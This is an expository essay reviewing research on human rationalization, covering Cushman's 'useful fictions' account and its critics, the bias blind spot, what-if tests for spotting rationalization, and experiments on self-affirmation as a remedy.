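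Cushman gives the hypothetical example of an infant who crawls to a high place and pulls back from the edge by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If she then explains her act as though she had a reason for it, she may conclude that heights are dangerous, or start wanting to avoid them. Her explanation, which Cushman calls a "useful fiction", is wrong about why she pulled back but can lead her to a true belief about heights.

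A child who instinctively pulls back from an edge would do so again without believing that heights are dangerous, but the belief can help her in situations that don't trigger the instinct. For example, it can lead her to worry about her little brother on the stairs. Cushman makes the same point about Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of them toxic. A woman who decides that the fish must be dangerous can work out that she shouldn't feed it to a sick relative, which the custom doesn't cover.

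Habits are harder to fit into this account, because a person who formed a habit through experience should have learned the relevant facts at the same time. Cushman replies that people forget those facts. Someone may know that he dislikes a restaurant but remember nothing about the meal, and he can recover something like the lost reason by asking what would explain the dislike.

### Working backwards from an act

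When a man sprints along a railway platform, onlookers conclude that he wants to catch the train and thinks it is about to leave. They assume that he is acting sensibly and ask which beliefs and desires would make running the sensible thing to do. Researchers who build computer models of this kind of inference call it inverse planning. Cushman argues that people do something similar with their own acts. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

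P(beliefs and desires | act) ∝ P(act | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

The left side is how probable a set of beliefs and desires is once we have seen the act. It is proportional (∝) to how probable the act would be if the person had those beliefs and desires, multiplied by how probable they were before we saw the act.

Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they bite and a 90 per cent chance that they are harmless, and then she jumps back from one. A sensible person would jump back nine times in ten if snakes bit, and one time in twenty if they were harmless. Multiplying these rates by her starting probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for biting and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for harmless, so she should now think it twice as likely that snakes bite as that they don't, a probability of 67 per cent. Cushman jokes that she might instead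 conclude that snakes shoot crossbows. That would explain her jump equally well, but it was so improbable beforehand that it remains improbable.

The calculation treats the jump as planned, which it wasn't, but it still gives a good answer because people have the instinct for a good reason: snakes are dangerous. Cushman's account differs here from Bem's self-perception theory. The woman in Cushman's example creates a new belief about snakes, whereas Bem's students thought they were finding out what they already believed.

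Her inference is only as reliable as the instinct behind it, and many people also jump back from harmless moths. Cushman expects people to ignore an act that they can easily blame on a misfired instinct, such as leaping away from a rubber snake, but they can do this only if they know the snake is rubber.

### How much is there to explain?

Cushman writes that people rationalize "all the time" and that some of the results look like gross errors. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, the psychologist Stafford (2020) re-examines the experiments and finds that people's ratings shifted only slightly, and that nobody went from disliking something to loving it. Participants who were tricked into thinking they had chosen a holiday destination raised their rating of it by about 0.07 on a six-point scale, or roughly 1 per cent. The shift was about 11 per cent of the scale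 in Brehm's study of household appliances and about 13 per cent in Festinger and Carlsmith's study of boring tasks.

Expressing an effect as a percentage of the scale can make it look smaller than the usual measure, *d*, does. Students paid $1 and those paid $20 differed by 1.40 points, a *d* of about 0.7. That is fairly large, because students within each group differed from one another by only a couple of points. But the figure comes from 20 students per group, and dissonance effects have generally shrunk or vanished in larger and better-controlled studies. These replications make Stafford's case stronger than he claimed, since he says he is questioning what the results mean and not whether they can be repeated.

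He also concedes that rationalization may be common and powerful in ordinary life, and that laboratory experiments may detect only a trace of it. This is plausible, since few people care much whether they said Greece or Thailand. But anyone already convinced that rationalization is powerful would say the same, and Stafford points out that Cushman's most striking cases are split-brain patients and Jason Bourne, the film spy who loses his memory and works out who he is from what he does.

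The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer go further in their reply, arguing that rationalization is rare. In one of their studies, 81 per cent of people said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of these explained that the man had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that he had tried to kill the five, only 27 per cent thought it wrong to push him. The reason people gave therefore seemed to be guiding their judgement.

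Dahl and Waltzer also checked the Fijian study. Cushman had said most of the mothers avoided the seafood simply because of the norm, but in interviews most said it could harm their babies. This weakens his example less than it seems to, because women who rationalize the taboo as he suggests should end up believing the seafood is harmful, and the interviews can't show whether the belief or the avoidance came first.

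### Old lessons in new places

Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg object that even if people learn from their instincts, habits and norms, what they learn is reliable only in some parts of life. Someone who moves from Boston to Brisbane soon corrects his driving habits, because he finds out at once when he makes a mistake. People don't get such quick feedback on saving for retirement, choosing a degree or getting married, because they make these decisions once or a few times and the results take decades to arrive. The world has also changed too fast for customs to keep up.

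Suppose a young man notices that his older colleagues save very little, and without thinking about it he does the same. He decides that he must be saving little because he doesn't need much. But his colleagues have generous pensions that the firm no longer offers. If he knew he was copying them, he could ask whether their situation was like his, but the reason he invented makes that harder.

The Weinbergs leave the question open. An investor who is too confident may also be too afraid of losses. These two errors could partly cancel, so an inaccurate belief might leave him better off. The Weinbergs want evidence about how often this happens. Cushman claims only that rationalization is beneficial on average and over time.

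Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle suggest that if rationalizing improves later planning, people who do more of it should make better plans, and preventing it should make their plans worse. They think cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people solve problems, might count in Cushman's favour. This is doubtful, because the therapy usually asks patients to test their explanations, which rationalizers don't do. Saxe and Nettle also mention people who repeatedly go over their past acts. These people tend to be depressed and anxious and aren't known for planning well.

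The little direct evidence is unfavourable. Warren Tierney and Eric Luis Uhlmann describe research in which people who rationalized their hiring decisions discriminated more between men and women, yet thought they were more objective. The research covers only one kind of decision, and it doesn't show that rationalizing made people discriminate more, because those who wanted to discriminate had more need of a rationalization.

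### The kind that protects people

Dana acted because she wanted the money, not on an instinct that had anything to teach her about change. Schwitzgebel and Ellis use her case in their reply to Cushman, where they complain that he describes one form of rationalization but not the typical one. They say people typically rationalize judgements as well as acts, often before acting, and because of something they would rather not mention. Cushman's theory about extracting information doesn't obviously apply to a case like Dana's.

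The psychologist Tomer Ullman also notes that if people explained their own acts by inverse planning, which infers the beliefs and desires behind an act from the act itself, they should explain other people's acts the same way. But someone who fails to study for a test may blame the dull material, yet call another person who fails to study lazy. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks people judge themselves more kindly because they need to keep seeing themselves as good and competent. He cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews, even though eating beef provides no evidence about whether cows have emotions.

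In his response to the commentaries, Cushman largely accepts this criticism. He now distinguishes self-serving rationalization, which psychologists traditionally call motivated reasoning, from the kind that passes information from instincts, habits and norms to deliberate thought. He says the two have different functions and consequences, so the benefits of one don't justify the other. He also agrees that people can rationalize before they act, and that the social benefits of rationalizing matter at least as much as the personal ones.

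The distinction is a good one, but it greatly weakens the claim that rationalization is rational. By Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition, the infant may not be rationalizing, because a distorting factor has to be poor evidence for the conclusion. An instinct that evolved because heights are dangerous is fairly good evidence that they are. They say something similar about intuition. A person with good grounds for trusting her sense that it is wrong to kill someone for his organs may look for an argument afterwards without rationalizing. The infant differs from her in not knowing whether her instincts are trustworthy.

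In some cases the two kinds are hard to separate, because learning from a sound reaction and justifying a prejudice may feel the same to the person doing it. Tierney and Uhlmann mention that people with negative automatic reactions to overweight people were more likely to want overweight employees to pay higher insurance premiums, and justified this by the cost. Like the woman with the snake, these people reacted first and then adopted a belief that made the reaction seem sensible. But weight bias isn't based on anything they would count as a good reason, and most of them would probably be unhappy to learn that it had influenced them.

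### Other uses for a made-up reason

The self-serving kind may not improve people's beliefs, but an old suggestion is that it helps them persuade others. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for changing other people's minds, which would explain why people are so good at finding arguments for their own side. In the same year William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. For example, Dana will look innocent if the newspaper seller challenges her, because she believes she is.

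Cushman thought that his theory and this one could both be true, but Altay and Mercier reply that the two theories predict different things. If people rationalized in order to make better decisions, an audience shouldn't matter much. Yet people asked to justify a choice often make a worse one, and they choose whatever will be easiest to defend. In a study from 2000, having to give reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise between two extremes and Americans less likely to, and each group moved towards what its own culture approves of. Altay and Mercier also say that people change their opinions less when they act in private, although in Harmon-Jones's small experiments people changed their views even after throwing away what they had written.

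People can persuade others without saying anything false. Psychologists often use a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but some see at once that it must cost 5. Wim De Neys reports that these people often can't say why until they have had time to think. They already had the right answer and needed the reasoning to explain it to somebody else.

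In *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) propose that rationalization makes people easier to predict. They begin with a problem for Cushman. Suppose a man has an inclination he can't name to walk his dog along the road instead of the river, and he concludes that he must be afraid of the river path. The next day he has both the inclination and the fear, so he notices that he avoids the path more strongly than his fear explains, and concludes that he must be more afraid than he thought. After enough walks he is terrified of the path, though he has learned nothing new about it. A careful reasoner would avoid this by counting the inclination only once, but he would have to recognize it as the same one each time.

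Stanford and colleagues add that rationalizing can make beliefs less accurate. In an earlier study, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were identical. They had adjusted their view of the facts to fit their moral judgement. This made their views more consistent and their behaviour easier to predict, which makes a person a more attractive partner in any joint project. The study supports the claim about accuracy well, but it doesn't show that anyone gained a partner by being consistent.

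Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones think rationalization helps people act, because conflicting thoughts push them towards conflicting acts. Someone who has accepted a job in Leeds but keeps thinking about the one she turned down in Bristol won't do her new job well. If she decides that Bristol was never right for her, she can get on with the work, and this helps her even if Bristol was slightly better. The Harmon-Joneses accept Cushman's account for cases where people had no firm view to begin with, and offer their own for cases where people did. As evidence, they cite the finding that people who are keener to pursue goals change their attitudes more after committing themselves. But this finding comes from dissonance research, which has a poor record of replication.

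Yong, Li and Kanazawa, in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, trace rationalization to a need for a coherent picture of oneself and the world, much as Jones did. People can seldom check directly whether an explanation is true, but they can quickly tell whether it fits what they already believe. An explanation that fits makes them confident enough to act, and a group whose members share one can cooperate on a large scale, as religions do. Being wrong may therefore sometimes do less harm than being incoherent. The need for coherence explains why rationalizations so often sound reasonable, but not why they so often flatter the person who makes them. Yong and colleagues therefore add a second motive, the desire to hold on to a preferred opinion even when one may know better.

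They also argue that only humans rationalize, though they admit that this is "boldly speculative". Altay and Mercier make the same claim and use it against Cushman, arguing that other animals also have instincts and habits and could learn from them in the same way. The Harmon-Joneses reply that capuchin monkeys come to like a treat less after rejecting it. The monkeys couldn't see which treat they were choosing, so the artefact that spoiled the ordinary free-choice experiments can't easily explain the result. But the result doesn't show that the monkeys made up a reason for rejecting the treat.

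### What it costs to be wrong about one's reasons

Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't deny that a false belief can make someone happier, more persuasive or more decisive, but they argue that rationalization is bad for knowledge. One reason is that it makes people overconfident. Even when a rationalizer's conclusion happens to be right, she will usually hold it more firmly than the evidence justifies, which matters if she is on a jury or about to do something morally doubtful.

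Rationalization also spoils discussion. Suppose a friend tells you that the stock market will rise tomorrow because a man on television said so. Even if you have no idea whether it will rise, you can point out that this is a poor reason to think so, and if it was his real reason, he should become less sure. But if his real reason is that he has just put his savings into shares, he will only look for another argument. Thinking it over by himself won't help either, because however carefully he examines the forecast, his belief doesn't rest on it.

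Suspicion makes this worse. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe Sara, who can see that Camila is rationalizing when Camila can't. Sara begins to doubt what Camila tells her, and doubts it more when she learns that Camila thinks Sara is the one rationalizing. Camila notices the doubt and trusts Sara less. Each ends up underestimating the other and loses her as a source of information.

The philosopher Jesse Summers has argued that sincere rationalizing can help people discover which reasons are good, because they come under pressure to act consistently with the reasons they give. Imagine a father who won't lend his daughter the car because he is annoyed with her, but who tells her, and believes, that the roads are too icy. When the roads are dry the following week, he has to lend her the car or admit that ice wasn't the problem. But if he finds another reason, such as the price of petrol, he has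 learned nothing.

There is some evidence that people do stay consistent. Uhlmann and his colleagues gave participants a moral dilemma about sacrificing some people to save others, and varied the race of those who would die. Race influenced which moral principle participants endorsed. Participants then applied the same principle to a second dilemma in which the race was different, although their original motive for choosing it no longer applied. So a rationalization can constrain a person's later judgments. But these participants had chosen their principle partly because of race, and staying consistent gave them no reason to reconsider it.

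Groups may gain more from rationalization than individuals do. A community of scholars benefits when some members passionately defend unpopular ideas against the weight of the evidence, because somebody ought to find the best case for those ideas. It may not matter how they arrived at their views. August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and other chemists could still test it.

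Biased arguments can lead a neutral listener to the right conclusion if she hears both sides. The driver with the squealing brakes could think of five points suggesting that his brakes were sound, and a salesman could think of five suggesting that they were worn. If the two men argue in front of a neighbour with no stake in the matter, she hears all ten points and correctly arrives at even odds, though both men are badly biased. If she hears only from drivers who hate garage bills, they all give her the same five points, and she ends up at 32 to 1 that the brakes are fine.

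Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that academic communities are often like the second case, with biases that favour some conclusions instead of cancelling out. Nearly all professional philosophers, for example, would be better off if Peter Singer were wrong about how much money they ought to give away. The neighbour also has to be able to tell a good point from a bad one, which is harder in moral philosophy than with brakes.

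A group can have advocates who aren't fooling themselves, since a barrister can argue one side of a case without believing it, but a barrister's case is usually over in weeks. Few people will spend ten years on an unpopular theory they think is probably false, so a scientist who overrates her own theory may be the only person willing to do the work.

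## How to tell rationalization from genuine reflection

A scientist who defends an unpopular theory for ten years may be rationalizing, or she may have seen something her colleagues missed. Her talks could sound the same either way. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two ways to tell the difference, both of which involve considering what the person would have thought if something had been different.

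### Two what-if tests

In the missing-reasons test, we imagine that the reasons a person gives had not been available to her. A rationalizer would have stayed about as confident, because she would have found other reasons or stopped looking for any. In the missing-wish test, we imagine that she had not favoured the conclusion. A rationalizer would then have thought her own reasons too weak to justify her confidence. (Schwitzgebel and Ellis call these Tests A and B.)

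Dana seems to be rationalizing by both tests. If last week's newspapers had been dry, she would probably have kept the $20 anyway, after remembering that the seller was once rude to her. If a stranger had kept the money, she would have thought two wet newspapers were a poor excuse.

The table applies the tests to Dana and four other people. A "yes" in either middle column is a sign, though not proof, that the person is rationalizing.

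| Person | As confident without these reasons? | Reasons too weak without the preference? | Really rationalizing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana, keeping the change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A reader who doubts the ice cream makers' study | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mitchell, if the critique of Kant he seized on is sound | Yes | No | Yes |
| A woman with many good reasons to think the earth is round | Yes | No | No |
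| The driver, if he would have gone to the garage without an excuse | No | Yes | Yes |

The reader suspects that the ice cream manufacturers gave the ice cream to healthier people. If they had clearly avoided that mistake, she would have looked for another. If she had not been suspicious, she would have wanted better evidence of the mistake. She gets the same answers as Dana, but her suspicion is reasonable, because a trade group has little reason to publish studies that would hurt sales. She would pass the missing-wish test if we imagined away only the preferences unrelated to the evidence, but we would already have to know which preferences those are.

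The answer to the missing-reasons test is also "yes" for anyone with plenty of good reasons. A woman who mentions photographs taken from space would be just as sure that the earth is round without them, because she also knows about time zones and eclipses. If Mitchell, who can't stand Kant's prose, makes a sound critique of Kant, he gets the same two answers as she does, since an unbiased student would have accepted the critique too. Unlike her, he would have accepted a weak argument for his view just as readily.

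The driver with the squealing brakes might have gone to the garage if he hadn't thought of reassuring reasons not to. Although those reasons affected his decision, he is still rationalizing, because he would have found them unconvincing if the repair had been free.

People can be wrong about their own motives even when they answer questions about them sincerely. Dana may sincerely say that she would have returned the money if her newspapers had been dry, and still be wrong. She would do better to ask what she would think of a stranger who kept it, because she can answer that without knowing her own motives.

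The philosopher Alfred Mele proposed a similar test for self-deception in his 2001 book *Self-Deception Unmasked*, but his relies on other people. Suppose we gave the evidence to people who are as intelligent and well educated as the believer, have no preference about the answer, and think about it at least as hard as she did. If she is deceiving herself, clearly more of them will reject her belief than accept it.

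One advantage of this impartial-observer test is that it can use real people. The driver could ask his neighbour about the brakes, though he would have to mention the worrying points as well as the reassuring ones.

The observers judge only the belief, however, not the reasons for it. Suppose the evidence Mitchell has read does count against Kant, but he relies on a silly objection. Impartial observers would agree with his conclusion, so their test would miss his rationalizing, while the missing-wish test would detect it. The observers would also agree with someone like Miguel, who has a decent reason for his belief and is only a little too confident. Some questions, such as how much people ought to give to charity, have few impartial observers.

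### Why looking inward is a poor check

Someone who worries that she is rationalizing will look for signs of it in her own mind. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that she is unlikely to find any, because most biases leave no conscious trace. A manager who favours a plan because she likes the colleague who wrote it notices that he knows the market well, but not that her liking for him is influencing her. She may also remember trying hard to be fair, and conclude that she reached her opinion in spite of her feelings.

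We trust our own sense that we have been fair much more than other people's assurances that they have been. We judge their fairness by what we know about people in general, such as that those who stand to gain from a plan tend to like it. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call this double standard the introspection illusion, and use it to explain the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself.

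The original evidence comes from *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002). Stanford students read short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances, and rated themselves less prone to these biases than the average American. Students also rated themselves less prone than their classmates, and travellers at San Francisco airport rated themselves less prone than other travellers. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how bias could have affected them.

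Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of these studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 people, reported in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*. They found a large blind spot (*d* = 1.00, interval 0.67 to 1.33).

A desire to look good probably explains some of the blind spot but not all of it. In the 2002 research, people did not claim to be better than others at everything. They admitted to putting things off and to being afraid of public speaking, which are failings that are easy to notice in oneself. The replication only partly supported this. Its participants thought they had fewer shortcomings than other people (*d* = 0.34), though the gap was larger for biases. FORRT lists the outcome as mixed.

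Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, suggest that the wording of the questions explains much of the rest of the blind spot. Participants read that people in general have a certain bias, and then say how much the average person has it. They say the average person has it because they have just been told so, but the description doesn't tell them anything about themselves in particular.

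In the first experiment, 653 Canadians and Americans rated themselves and the average participant on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave others an average rating of 4.73 and themselves 4.20 (*d* = 0.45). About 74 per cent rated others above the middle of the scale, and about 50 per cent rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more, as one would expect if the description mainly determined how people rated others.

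That greater variety is weak evidence, since people know more about themselves than about an average stranger and so have more to disagree about. The halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities seem better, is a better argument against the introspection illusion. People can hardly ever notice it in themselves, and the 2002 studies found a marked blind spot for it, but Mandel and colleagues found a *d* of only 0.12, the smallest of their 14 biases. If they are right, people are less conceited about their introspection than psychologists had thought, but their introspection is no more accurate.

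Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, studied how people check themselves for bias. In one study, 127 Cornell students judged whether ratings of traits such as intelligence and honesty came from a wish to be accurate or a wish to look good. Some judged ratings they had just given themselves, some judged ratings by another student, and the rest judged ratings that they or the average student might give. Students saw the least bias in the ratings they had just given themselves.

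The researchers then asked the students how they had decided. On a scale from 1 to 9, students judging themselves said they searched their own minds more (5.38) than students judging others said they tried to imagine the other person's thoughts (4.39). Those judging others relied more on general ideas about how people behave (5.74 against 4.60).

Students saw more bias in another person's ratings the further those ratings were from what a typical student would say, with a correlation of 0.39. For their own ratings, the correlation was 0.09. An earlier study of people's predictions about their own futures found correlations of 0.45 for another person's predictions and −0.01 for their own. The figures come from about 25 to 30 people each, so they are imprecise. Still, a student needs no insight into her motives to notice that she has given herself very high marks, and the students seem not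 to have used that information.

The students were also more willing to admit that they might be biased in general than that they had just been biased. Admitting to bias in general is therefore a poor safeguard against rationalization. Dana could agree that people often fool themselves about money, and that she sometimes does too, yet still be sure she is right about the newspapers.

### Biases that people admit to

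People notice some influences on their beliefs, especially those they approve of. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked 347 people in the United States whether they believed claims such as that God exists or that people have free will, which way their evidence pointed, and whether believing each claim would make them, for example, a better friend.

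Participants believed 90 per cent of the claims they thought their evidence favoured, and 17 per cent of the others. But when a claim was among the fifth with the most moral value, they believed it 43 per cent of the time even when they said the evidence did not favour it. They generally felt justified in doing so.

In another experiment, 1,070 people read about one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants in the 1990s. One study had found that white customers left larger tips than other customers, and the other had found no difference. Some readers learned only the methods and aims, while others also learned the results. Readers who knew the first study's result rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among those who didn't. Knowing the second study's result did not affect its rating.

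The readers who had marked the study down were also the most likely to say they had been influenced by whether it is disrespectful to judge people's tipping by their race. They rated this influence 4.24 out of 7, compared with 3.59 among readers who knew only the study's methods and aims. Across all groups, 74 per cent of readers thought it had influenced them by the right amount.

In a third experiment, with 700 people, those who rejected the finding of a racial difference thought concern about respect had affected them about as much as it affected other participants, so they had no blind spot about this bias. People who accepted the finding thought others were more biased than they were.

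The quality ratings changed by only about a third of a point. The researchers had also reminded participants of their moral opinion just before asking whether it had influenced them, which may have suggested an answer. But everyone got a similar reminder, and the people whose judgement had shifted reported the most influence.

These people probably weren't rationalizing, since someone who says she doubted a study because its conclusion seemed disrespectful has named what distorted her judgment. Cusimano and Lombrozo found in an earlier paper, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, that people think moral considerations can justify a belief that the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. Few people would say the same of greed or envy. We therefore have some reason to believe a person who reports an influence she is proud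 of, but less reason to believe Dana when she says the $20 had nothing to do with her decision.

### Does a tainted origin discredit a belief?

Even if Mitchell's friends show that he rejects Kant's arguments only because he dislikes the prose, that doesn't mean the arguments work. Calling a belief false because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Jones's Baptist may be right about baptism even if he is wrong about why he is a Baptist.

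The origin of a belief can still affect how confident the believer should be. A stopped clock may show the right time, but someone who learns that it has stopped no longer has a reason to trust it. Similarly, Mitchell should reread Kant before saying that Kant was wrong, though he needn't conclude that Kant was right.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider the reply that only the quality of an argument matters, since others can test it whatever its author's motives, as chemists could test Kekulé's proposed structure for benzene. The reply is weaker in moral philosophy, where readers often share the author's wishes. It also doesn't help Mitchell much, because he needs to know how far to trust his own opinion now, though other people may eventually sort out the arguments about Kant.

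Kant's writings may contain examples of rationalization. He argued that women and servants shouldn't vote, and that masturbation is in one respect worse than suicide. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that sexism, class prejudice and prudishness motivated these arguments, though they admit this is speculation. A reader can see that the arguments are weak without knowing Kant's motives, so the suspicion is more useful with his better arguments. It gives us a reason to check more carefully those that defend what respectable people of his time already believed.

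A person can also start with bad grounds for an opinion and later find good ones, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis call basis shifting. Suppose Mitchell believes on bad grounds that Kant is wrong, then becomes a Kant scholar and, after years of work, finds a decisive objection. He still believes Kant is wrong, but his opinion now depends on the objection. If somebody answered the objection, his reaction would be some evidence of whether the shift was real. If his opinion really depended on the objection, he would become less confident, unless he had other good objections. If he only cared about Kant being wrong, he would look for a new objection.

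Someone who once rationalized an opinion can claim to have since found better grounds for it, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis grant only that this is sometimes reasonable. The claim becomes harder to believe the more often a person makes it. A professor might get ten unrelated opinions from her parents, study each one, and say that she has found good independent grounds for all ten. If honest study had a one-in-four chance of changing her mind each time, the chance that all ten opinions would survive is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent. Unless her parents were unusually sensible, some of her studying was probably rationalization, though the calculation doesn't show which opinions it affected.

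### Reflective equilibrium

Both rationalizers and careful moral philosophers choose principles to fit what they already think. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium, in which we start with our judgements about particular cases and with principles that might explain them. When the two conflict, we revise whichever we are less sure of, and we continue until they fit.

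For example, a man believes that lying is always wrong, but also that a woman was right to lie to a murderer who asked where her friend was hiding. He is more confident that the woman was right than that lying is always wrong, so he changes his principle to allow lies that save a life. He also believes that people should pay their debts, but thinks that the £30 he owes his brother doesn't matter. This time he is more confident in the principle, so he pays his brother.

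Dana also adjusts her principles, but she never considers giving up the judgement that she may keep the money. Rawls would not have let her start from that judgement, because he set aside judgements people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. She would also have to apply her principles to other cases. If she may keep extra change because almost everyone does, then a seller she overpays may keep the extra money if most sellers would.

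Peter Singer and other critics object that people can follow the method of reflective equilibrium and end up with a more consistent version of their prejudices. Excluding judgements that benefit the person making them doesn't remove those that come from upbringing or disgust. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the philosophers who chose principles to fit their verdicts had nothing to gain from those verdicts, and they could have felt that they were using reflective equilibrium. Defenders reply that people should also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. That helps only those who can consider them fairly, and a rationalizer can't be relied on to do that.

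### Outward signs

Because introspection is unreliable, it makes sense to look for signs of rationalization in how people argue, including oneself. A sign is weaker evidence the more often honest reasoners show it too. Suppose that four in five rationalizers switch to a new reason when someone refutes their old one, and that two in five honest reasoners do the same. Seeing someone switch should then double the odds that he is rationalizing, for example from even to 2 to 1. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a sign that many honest reasoners also show can't be much stronger evidence than this.

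The best-known sign of rationalization is switching reasons, as students did in Haidt's study of moral dumbfounding when an experimenter kept refuting them. But people often have reasons they can't state. An experienced nurse may be sure that a patient is getting worse, give a reason that turns out to be wrong, then give another, and still be right about the patient. Someone with several good reasons will also move on to the next when one is refuted. Switching is more suspicious if she is just as confident after four reasons have been refuted, or if she would never have accepted the new reason from an opponent.

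Another sign of rationalization is a standard that changes depending on who benefits. In one study, whether prejudiced participants considered grades or test scores more important depended on which the Black applicant lacked. After the 2000 US presidential election, 94 per cent of George W. Bush's supporters thought the Supreme Court's ruling on the Florida recount was fair, compared with 17 per cent of Al Gore's, according to a Gallup poll that Ehrlinger and colleagues cite.

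A gap that size makes it likely that the result influenced many people's idea of fairness. The poll can't show which side it influenced more, or which Bush supporters would have called the same ruling fair if it had helped Gore. The sign is also misleading if two cases differ in a way that matters. A mother who lets her older son stay out late but not his younger brother may be doing so because the younger boy is 12.

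A third sign is that the person can't say what would change her mind. If the driver would keep driving whatever the mechanic found, the spring inspection isn't his reason for driving. But people are rightly certain of some things, and hardly anyone could describe evidence that would persuade them that seven is an even number or that torturing children for fun is acceptable. A clever rationalizer can also name evidence that will never turn up. Colin, for example, might say that he would stop thinking of the £600 as a loan if the bank proved that he never meant to repay it.

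### Accusing other people of rationalizing

People see rationalization most readily in those who disagree with them. In one of the 2002 studies, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the researchers told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. Those who thought they had done well called the test reasonably valid, and the others called it invalid. Each student tended to think the other's opinion was more biased than their own.

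Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe another study in which students read a fellow student's anonymous opinions on ten political subjects. The more they disagreed with the opinions, the less they thought good reasons had shaped them (a correlation of −0.58). Disagreement was only weakly related to how much bias they saw (0.18). It seems that people mostly fail to see their opponents' good reasons, and then attribute the opposing views to bias.

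People can also be too cynical about others' motives. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross cite research in which participants overestimated how much payment would influence other people's decisions to give blood. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin concludes that people recognize and often exaggerate bias in human judgment, except in their own.

People with a stake in a question usually know something about it too. Ehrlinger and colleagues asked students to imagine a student panel advising their university. Some imagined a panel on whether admissions should stop taking ethnicity into account. Others imagined one on whether to open a weight room reserved for varsity athletes, who play for the university's official teams, to intramural athletes, who play in its internal competitions. Each student marked a 16-centimetre line to show whether a panel member's background would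 help or hinder clear thinking. The table gives the marks' average distance from the middle in centimetres, and positive numbers mean that students thought the background would help.

| Who was judging | Panel member from their own group | Panel member from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White students | 0.53 | −1.89 |
| Minority students | 2.86 | −2.40 |
| Varsity athletes | 2.41 | −4.22 |
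| Intramural athletes | 0.90 | −2.14 |

All four groups thought that having a stake in the matter would bias the other side's view but not their own. Each could have been partly right, because a minority student may know things about admissions that others don't, and may also want a particular answer. If the panel ignored everyone with a stake, it would miss much of what it needed to hear.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that being quick to accuse others of rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, because it gives us an excuse to dismiss what they say. A student who likes Kant may find it much easier to say that Mitchell just hates Kant's prose than to answer his objection, but the objection may be good even if she is right about Mitchell.

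A charge of rationalization is more useful for deciding how far to rely on someone's word. If Mitchell says that scholars have demolished Kant, his friends have reason to check whether he read any who disagree. They also need evidence about how he reached his view, such as signs that he stopped reading at the first harsh critique. They should be able to say what would change their minds about him, which Jones could hardly have done with his Baptist.

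## What helps people stop rationalizing

Telling Mitchell that he rejects Kant only because he hates the prose may just give him something else to argue about. Most tested remedies start earlier and try to make it less painful to be wrong, change how people look for reasons, or get somebody else to check the reasons. Most of the experiments measure whether people reason less one-sidedly, often about things that don't affect them personally, and far fewer measure whether people stop making excuses.

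### Feeling secure enough to be wrong

Steele proposed that people mainly want to see themselves as good and capable. If so, reminding them of something they value should make an unwelcome fact easier to accept. In the usual exercise, called self-affirmation, people rank a list of values and write for a few minutes about the one that matters most to them. Ellen might write about her friends. Her envy of her sister should then threaten her opinion of herself less, and she would have less need to blame the trains.

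The original experiments, in Steele and Liu's *Dissonance processes as self-affirmation* (1983), are weak evidence that self-affirmation reduces rationalization. They were very small, and they used induced compliance, a method whose best-known effect 39 laboratories have since failed to reproduce. If that dissonance effect is in doubt, it is unclear what affirmation removed in 1983.

Other researchers tested the affirmation exercise on people reading unwelcome evidence. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, had women read an article linking caffeine to breast cancer. Women to whom the warning applied were more likely than other women to reject it, unless they had first done the exercise. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, reported that affirmation made supporters and opponents of the death penalty less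 biased against evidence that contradicted their views.

Larger studies have been disappointing. Schools had tried the exercise hoping to narrow the gap in grades between racial groups. *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation Effects and Theorized Sources of Heterogeneity* describes a replication that used the same procedures in a place where an earlier trial had succeeded. It found no benefit, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.10. Grades have little to do with excuses, but political beliefs are closer. Eight research teams pooled 11 experiments on whether affirmation makes people less partisan, for example in which facts they accept or how they feel about the other party. The extra effect on the people who should have felt most threatened was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 (interval −0.011 to 0.006).

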